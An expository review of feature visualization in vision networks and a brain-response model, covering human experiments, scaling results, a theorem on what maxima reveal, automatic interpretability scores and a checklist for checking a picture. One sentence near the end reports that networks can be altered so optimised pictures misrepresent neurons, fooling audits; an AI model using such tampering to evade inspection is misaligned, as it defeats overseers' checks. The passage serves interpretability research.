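TRIBE v2, which Meta released in 2026, predicts fMRI responses at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used optimised images to test whether the model had learned what different regions respond to. They maximised the average prediction for a region minus the average for the rest of the cortex, because maximising the region alone tended to excite many regions at once. They didn't use an image generator, since a face in the result could then have come from the generator.

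Bladon and Bent ran the search five times for each of seven regions. The images for V1, the first visual area, showed small edges, and the patterns grew larger and more organised up to V4. The images for the fusiform face area contained eyes, noses and mouths. The images for an area that responds to places contained only straight lines, which they were reluctant to interpret as scenes.

The images for MT, an area that responds to movement, showed streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, although the program could optimise only a still image. Bladon and Bent suggest that the video network behind TRIBE v2 has learned to detect signs of movement in still pictures. They would need to optimise a video to tell this apart from a response to real movement.

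For the face area, they also compared the optimised image with three other kinds of input. The unit of the predictions is approximately one standard deviation from the average response.

| Image | Predicted response of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The predicted response to the optimised image is about 4.2 times the response to the photograph. The exact ratio means little, because zero on this scale is the average response, not the absence of a response. Measured from the response to noise, the ratio falls to about 3.6. The comparison also uses only one photograph, converted to greyscale, and another might have produced a stronger response.

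A high prediction didn't guarantee a clear face either. The image with the highest prediction wasn't clearly the most face-like. Bladon and Bent also replaced one of the five face-area images in their main figure with the clearest face their program had produced, so the figure somewhat overstates how recognisable a typical result is.

All of these responses are predictions. Bladon and Bent did not scan anyone viewing the images, and they leave tests with people to future work. Shinkle and Lescroart's scans make it plausible that such images would excite a real face area, but Shinkle and Lescroart used a different model, and their scans are not evidence for the fourfold difference.

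## How far a picture of a neuron can be trusted

An image optimised to excite a neuron often does so far more strongly than any photograph. Defenders of the method argue that the image also explains the neuron better, because it contains the features that make the neuron respond and leaves out those that merely tend to appear with them. Researchers have tested this claim through experiments on people and networks and through mathematical analysis, and the results only partly support it.

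### Cause and correlation

*Feature Visualization* makes the argument in a few sentences. Anyone who wants to apply the pictures to photographs also needs a fourth step:

1. A photograph mixes what makes a neuron respond with things that often accompany it.
2. Gradient ascent changes an image only in ways that raise the activation.
3. Whatever appears in the finished image is therefore a cause of the activation.
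4. The same causes make the neuron respond to ordinary photographs.

A photograph that excites a neuron doesn't show which part of the image matters. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, where either the bird or the branch could be the cause. But a large collection also contains flying birds and empty branches, and a researcher can cover the branch and measure again. Photographs are a real problem only when two things almost always appear together, like a dog's eyes and its face. Even *Feature Visualization* concedes that dataset examples have a "big advantage" in variety, since they can show what excites a neuron weakly as well as strongly.

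The second step is less secure, because the image prior also shapes the picture. Following the gradient can also produce a misleading picture, since raising one unit's activation may raise another's even more. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an image optimised for the class "hartebeest" is likely to also excite the output neuron for "impala" strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. The horns and brown coat do make the hartebeest neuron respond, but they don't distinguish it from the impala neuron. Nguyen and colleagues suggest maximising the unit's softmax share of its layer, instead of its activation, to favour features that excite only this unit.

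Researchers also influence the pictures. An essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems distinguishes two kinds of "iterative tweaking". The program adjusts the pixels, and researchers adjust the program, keeping the changes that make the pictures more intelligible. The essay compares this to a psychologist who tries several analyses of the same data and keeps the one that gives a significant result. Because researchers chose the method for its clear pictures, those pictures are weak evidence that neurons detect things people understand. The essay adds that most methods suppress high-frequency patterns, although nobody has proved that networks ignore such patterns in photographs.

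This criticism applies more to the method as a whole than to comparisons between neurons. If a researcher uses the same settings for every channel, and one picture shows fur while another shows wheels, the difference must come from the channels or from chance in the optimisation.

### From extreme images to ordinary ones

The fourth step can fail even if the first three are true. Suppose a neuron's activation is

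a = p + 5q

where p is the strength of a pattern that is common in photographs and q the strength of one that almost never occurs in them. If the optimisation requires p² + q² = 1, the best image has p ≈ 0.20 and q ≈ 0.98, so the picture consists almost entirely of the rare pattern. Both patterns do cause the neuron to respond. But in photographs q is nearly always 0, so the differences in activation between one photograph and another come from p, which the picture barely shows.

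An image prior is meant to exclude such rare patterns, but it works only to the extent that it describes photographs correctly. The optimised face for TRIBE v2 has a predicted response about four times that of a photograph, which suggests how far the search can go beyond ordinary images.

A neuron's picture may also omit a pattern that brings the neuron to 70% of its highest activation, even though that pattern could account for most of the neuron's activity on photographs.

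### Predicting which photograph excites a channel

A picture that explains a neuron should help someone predict how the neuron responds to new images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what they believed was the first test of this on the inner layers of a network.

In each trial, a participant saw two photographs. One strongly excited a chosen channel in GoogLeNet, and the other produced one of the channel's lowest activations. The participant had to pick the photograph that strongly excited the channel, using nine reference images that produced very high activations in it and nine that produced very low ones. In some trials the reference images were made with the 2017 method, and in others they were photographs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

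Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. They were right in 82% of trials with optimised references and 92% with photographs. With photographs, they also gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and with more confidence. Without references, they were close to chance.

The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without expert knowledge, and covered 80 channels. It also varied the number of reference images. The margins in the table are two standard errors.

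| Experiment and references | Photographs | Optimised images |
|---|---|---|
| First: nine high and nine low | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
| Second: nine high and nine low | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |
| Second: one high | 73 ± 4% | 64 ± 5% |

Optimised pictures contain information about how a channel responds to photographs, but real examples contain more. Many articles present a neuron with a single optimised picture, which gives the reader rather little help. Experts did no better than other people.

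Borowski and colleagues also checked whether published pictures are unusually clear. In the first experiment, nine of the 45 channels had been hand-picked because they seemed easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on these, but the difference wasn't significant. With only nine such channels, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

Participants disagreed about how well the optimised pictures explained the photographs, and their average rating was roughly neutral on a scale from −100 to 100. Some found the pictures exhausting to interpret, and four said their first gut feeling was the most reliable guide. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

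Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage as references because the participants also had to choose between photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how networks process natural images, so this is the right test. That is a good answer if the question is which references are more useful, but it doesn't settle whether optimised pictures are better at separating what causes a neuron to respond from what only accompanies the cause. Suppose a neuron detects birds, and the birds in both the references and the test photographs sit on branches. A participant who wrongly concludes that the neuron detects branches will still choose the right photograph.

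### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

Comments from reviewers and audiences led to a second study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). Its premise was that someone who knows what causes a response should be able to predict how that response changes when part of an image disappears.

They prepared each trial as follows:

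1. They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel in GoogLeNet.
2. They covered part of it with a plain square, 90 pixels on each side, and measured the activation for every possible position of the square.
3. They kept two copies: one with the square where it reduced the activation most, and one with the square where the activation stayed highest.
4. They asked the participant which copy excited the channel more.

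If the channel detects dogs' heads, for example, the right answer is the copy in which the head is still visible. A participant who believes that the channel detects grass will probably choose wrongly. Unlike the earlier task, this one can therefore separate what activates the channel from what only appears alongside it.

Five groups of 50 paid online participants answered questions about 18 channels. One group saw no reference images. The other four groups saw nine images: optimised pictures, photographs, a mixture of five photographs and four optimised pictures, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch. The researchers also calculated how often two simple rules would give the right answer without any references.

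| Basis for the choice | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| No references | 60 ± 3% |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: cover the area with less variation | 63% |
| Optimised pictures | 67–68 ± 4% |
| Photographs, mixture or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |

All four kinds of reference helped slightly compared with no references, and no kind was significantly better than the others. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness can't explain the low scores.

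This experiment is the fairest to optimised images because it tests the advantage their defenders claim. The optimised images no longer did worse than photographs, but they didn't do better either. They could still have a small advantage, since the margins of error are about half as large as the gain from having any references at all. The test is also limited because the square covers about 16% of GoogLeNet's usual input, so it often hides some of the cause along with some of the background.

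Accuracy varied widely between channels. The task was fairly easy for one channel that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, but for many others participants were close to chance whichever references they had. A method's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the picture of a particular channel is useful.

### Larger and newer networks

Both studies used GoogLeNet, a design from 2014. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, since they have more neurons and may not need to use each one for several purposes. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using the task from the first study. They chose 767 units at random from nine networks, which ranged from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. The training sets ranged from about a million images to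 400 million. More than 1,900 online participants gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed all quality checks.

With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network. Neither network size nor the amount of training data made a clear difference. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, scored a little lower than GoogLeNet, though most differences between networks weren't statistically significant.

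Photographs were also more helpful than optimised pictures for all nine networks. Results were similar across the networks, with one exception, a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Its optimised pictures were significantly more useful than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, probably because such networks produce less noise. Photographs were still far more useful for this version.

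With optimised pictures, participants tended to do worse on networks that classify more accurately. This may reflect the method more than the networks. Researchers had tuned the 2017 recipe on GoogLeNet, and Fel and colleagues found that it failed on newer designs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each unit, but kept the rest of the recipe. The results with photographs don't depend on any recipe, so they are better evidence that scale doesn't help.

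### Moderately exciting photographs

In the same study, Zimmermann and colleagues directly tested whether extreme images explain ordinary behaviour. In the standard task, the two photographs came from the very top and bottom of a unit's range. For ResNet-50 and a version trained like CLIP, they replaced these photographs with slightly less extreme ones, at about the 99th percentile of activation instead of the maximum, and kept the reference images the same.

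Accuracy fell almost to chance with optimised references. It also dropped sharply with photographs as references, and fell further when the test photographs came from the 95th or 85th percentile. Units that were easy to predict in the standard task often became hard, so high accuracy at the extreme did not guarantee high accuracy at lower percentiles.

The harder task would be unfair if a unit behaved one way at the very top of its activation range and another way below it. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a separate peak of very high activations, but found that the activations thinned out smoothly. This makes a sudden change of behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two different groups of images can have overlapping activations. In either case, people couldn't tell from the references what most images that excite the unit look like.

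This is a serious problem for the fourth step of the argument, and replacing optimised pictures with the photographs that activate the neuron most doesn't solve it. The researchers who studied the curve detectors avoided it by sampling photographs at every level of activation.

### What the experiments leave open

All these experiments measured one skill, predicting a unit's response to photographs. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that their task doesn't test other uses of optimised images, such as comparing networks. Optimisation can show how an image would have to change for a second neuron to respond too, or how a feature develops during training. It also works when the original training images aren't available, which Nguyen and colleagues count among its advantages. Dataset examples can't easily replace it for these purposes.

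Another reply is that nobody should use the pictures alone. *Feature Visualization* checks its interpretations against dataset examples. The 2021 study tested the combination and found no benefit, but its participants saw nine images in total, so each optimised picture replaced a photograph. The study didn't test adding nine optimised pictures to nine photographs, which would give a researcher more information than either group had.

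Most of this evidence concerns the 2017 method, and newer methods might do better. Fel and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues each found that people preferred their newer pictures or made better use of them. But an improvement over older optimised pictures isn't necessarily an improvement over photographs. Comparisons are also difficult because each group chose its own tests. Fel and colleagues proposed a benchmark in 2023, but two years later Görgün and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked exhaustive benchmarks and clearly defined measures.

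### Comparing the paths of two images

An optimised picture of a cat and a photograph of a cat can both excite the "cat" neuron while activating quite different neurons in earlier layers. The optimised picture then shows how the network responds to that picture, but not necessarily how it responds to cats. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for this difference.

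They used output neurons in GoogLeNet, because the labels fix what each one should respond to. For every layer, they ranked the activations that an image produced and calculated how well the rankings for two images agreed. They then compared three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph with the optimised picture of its class. If r stands for the average agreement, the picture's score in a layer is

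score = (r[picture] − r[different]) / (r[same] − r[different])

A score of 1 means the picture resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if the three values of r are 0.35 for the picture, 0.30 for different classes and 0.50 for the same class, the score is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25.

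The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. By this measure, in most layers the picture of a cat is no more like photographs of cats than a photograph of a pizza is. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures don't explain how the network processes natural images.

The result is strong evidence that the pictures are unusual inputs, but the test does not fully support the conclusion. The score compares all the activations in a layer, including those that have no effect on the "cat" neuron. Photographs of cats share sofas, floors and lighting as well as paws. If optimisation works as its defenders claim, it should leave out the sofas, and this alone would lower the score. Geirhos and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept differences in simple features but expect agreement in the layers that respond to parts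 of objects, and the scores in many of those layers were also low. A test limited to the neurons that contribute most to the "cat" neuron's activation would be more decisive.

The test also covered only one network, one method and output neurons. Geirhos and colleagues describe it as a minimum requirement for trusting a method, so a method that passes could still mislead in other ways.

Researchers have shown that someone with access to a network can alter it so that optimised pictures misrepresent what its neurons respond to, while the network classifies photographs almost exactly as before. This makes the pictures unsafe for auditing a network from an untrusted source.

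### What a maximum can reveal about a function

Geirhos and colleagues proved that even perfect optimisation would give no general guarantee that a picture of a unit can be trusted. Their proof treats a unit as a function f that takes an image x, with every colour value between 0 and 1, and outputs an activation between 0 and 1. Suppose a user knows exactly which images give the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. The user then applies some rule to predict f(x) for every other image.

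One rule needs no pictures at all: always predict the value halfway between the two activations. Its error is never more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

By the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error than the halfway guess if the user knows only that f is a neural network, even one trained in the standard way to fit its data. For every unit, there is another unit with exactly the same two pictures for which the rule does no better than that guess.

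A single pixel is enough to see why. Compare

f(x) = x

g(x) = x/9 + (80/9) · max(x − 0.9, 0)

Both are 0 for a black pixel and 1 for a white one, so their pictures are identical. But at x = 0.9, f is 0.9 and g is only 0.1. Whatever a user predicts for this pixel will be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of the two functions. More extreme examples bring the error up to 0.5. The user can't tell whether a light grey pixel gives an activation closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Knowing that the activation always rises with brightness wouldn't help, because this is true of both functions.

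A user is guaranteed to be able to predict a neuron's activation from its pictures only if the neuron computes a very simple function, such as a constant or a straight line with one input, which can be worked out from its two end points. If the user knows that the activation can change only slowly as the image changes, the pictures can at least show whether the activation on a given image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

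With two or more pixels, the guarantee no longer holds, even for weighted sums. The functions 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ are both highest when both pixels are white and lowest when both are black. If only the first pixel is white, the first function gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

This last case depends on which images are allowed. If the user fixes the norm of the image, as Erhan and colleagues did, instead of limiting each pixel separately, the best image and its response are enough to recover the weights. In the earlier example with weights of 3 and 4, multiplying the best image, (0.6, 0.8), by its response, 5, gives both weights. The negative result for weighted sums therefore comes from the limits on the pixels. For neurons deep inside a network, though, a picture wouldn't be enough to determine the neuron's behaviour even under a different constraint, because their responses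 are far more complicated.

The theorem concerns the worst case. An error on any possible image counts, including noise that no camera would produce, and the user has no dataset examples or other knowledge of the network. The theorem is therefore compatible with the 82% accuracy that Borowski's participants achieved on photographs, because pictures can be informative about many neurons without being guaranteed to be informative about any particular one.

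### Measuring interpretability without people

Tests on people are too expensive to run on every neuron. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that covering the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop automatic measures. They also tested whether units are easier to interpret if they respond to a small area of the image or respond rarely, but neither property reliably predicted the participants' accuracy.

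*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) presented the Machine Interpretability Score, which needs no human judgements for a new unit. Its values correlate well with the earlier results from people. According to the web page for *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a version of the same work, the score also puts the networks from the 2023 study in nearly the same order as the participants' answers did. The researchers then tested the score's predictions in a new experiment with people.

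An automatic score makes it possible to search a whole network for its clearest and least clear units. But the score's agreement with the 2023 data only shows that it matches people's results on the 2023 task, in which they chose between photographs from the extremes of a unit's range. A unit could score high and still be unpredictable at moderate activations. This weakness would matter more if such scores were used to train more interpretable networks, as the researchers hope, because training could improve the score without making the units easier to understand.

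*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) examined how many neurons a study needs. It collected people's judgements of 80 neurons in DINOv2, which gave an average score of 0.5555, and then checked how well smaller samples would have reproduced that average.

| Sample | Typical deviation |
|---|---|
| 10 neurons | 0.0291 |
| 30 neurons | 0.0142 |
| 60 neurons | 0.0057 |

Using more neurons improved the estimate faster than asking more questions about each. Cutting the test to three trials with a single image gave a deviation of 0.0278, about the same as using only ten neurons. The table probably makes large samples look too accurate, because 60 of the same 80 neurons will have nearly the same average as all 80. The number of neurons still matters when judging the earlier experiments. The 2021 study collected thousands of answers but covered only 18 channels, so it is a less reliable guide to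 GoogLeNet as a whole than the number of answers might suggest.

Someone who wants to understand one neuron needs the opposite approach, with many trials on that neuron.

### Checking one picture

Geirhos and colleagues recommend optimised pictures for exploring a network but not for confirming an explanation, and always together with other methods. Suppose a picture of a channel seems to show a bird's beak. A careful user could check this as follows:

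1. **Repeat the optimisation.** Use several random starting images and at least one other image prior. If the beak appears with only one prior, the prior may have supplied it.
2. **Compare activations.** Measure how strongly the picture and a large set of photographs excite the channel. If the picture's activation is far above all the others, it may show a pattern that never matters in practice.
3. **Look at other channels.** If an eye detector in the same layer responds even more strongly to the picture, the picture doesn't show what is special about this channel.
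4. **Sample photographs at every level of activation.** The strongest examples may all contain beaks while the moderate ones contain thorns and pencils. This can also reveal facets that the picture left out.
5. **Make predictions.** Write down the explanation, then choose the more exciting photograph in pairs whose activations are still hidden. Include pairs with moderate activations. Someone who guesses gets 15 or more out of 20 right only about 2% of the time.
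6. **Edit photographs.** Cover the beak and measure the activation, then do the same with an equally large patch elsewhere on the bird. If both reduce the activation equally, the beak isn't the cause.
7. **Trace the activation back.** Find which channels in the layer before contribute most to the response, once for the picture and once for photographs of birds. If they are different channels, the picture excites the neuron by another route.

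Editing photographs deserves the most effort because it tests what causes a channel to respond, using the kind of image the network normally processes. Covering part of a photograph with a plain square can itself affect the result, because the square's edges may excite or suppress the channel. Repeating the test with a blurred patch or, in a photograph of a bird, a patch filled with that bird's feathers helps to check for this.
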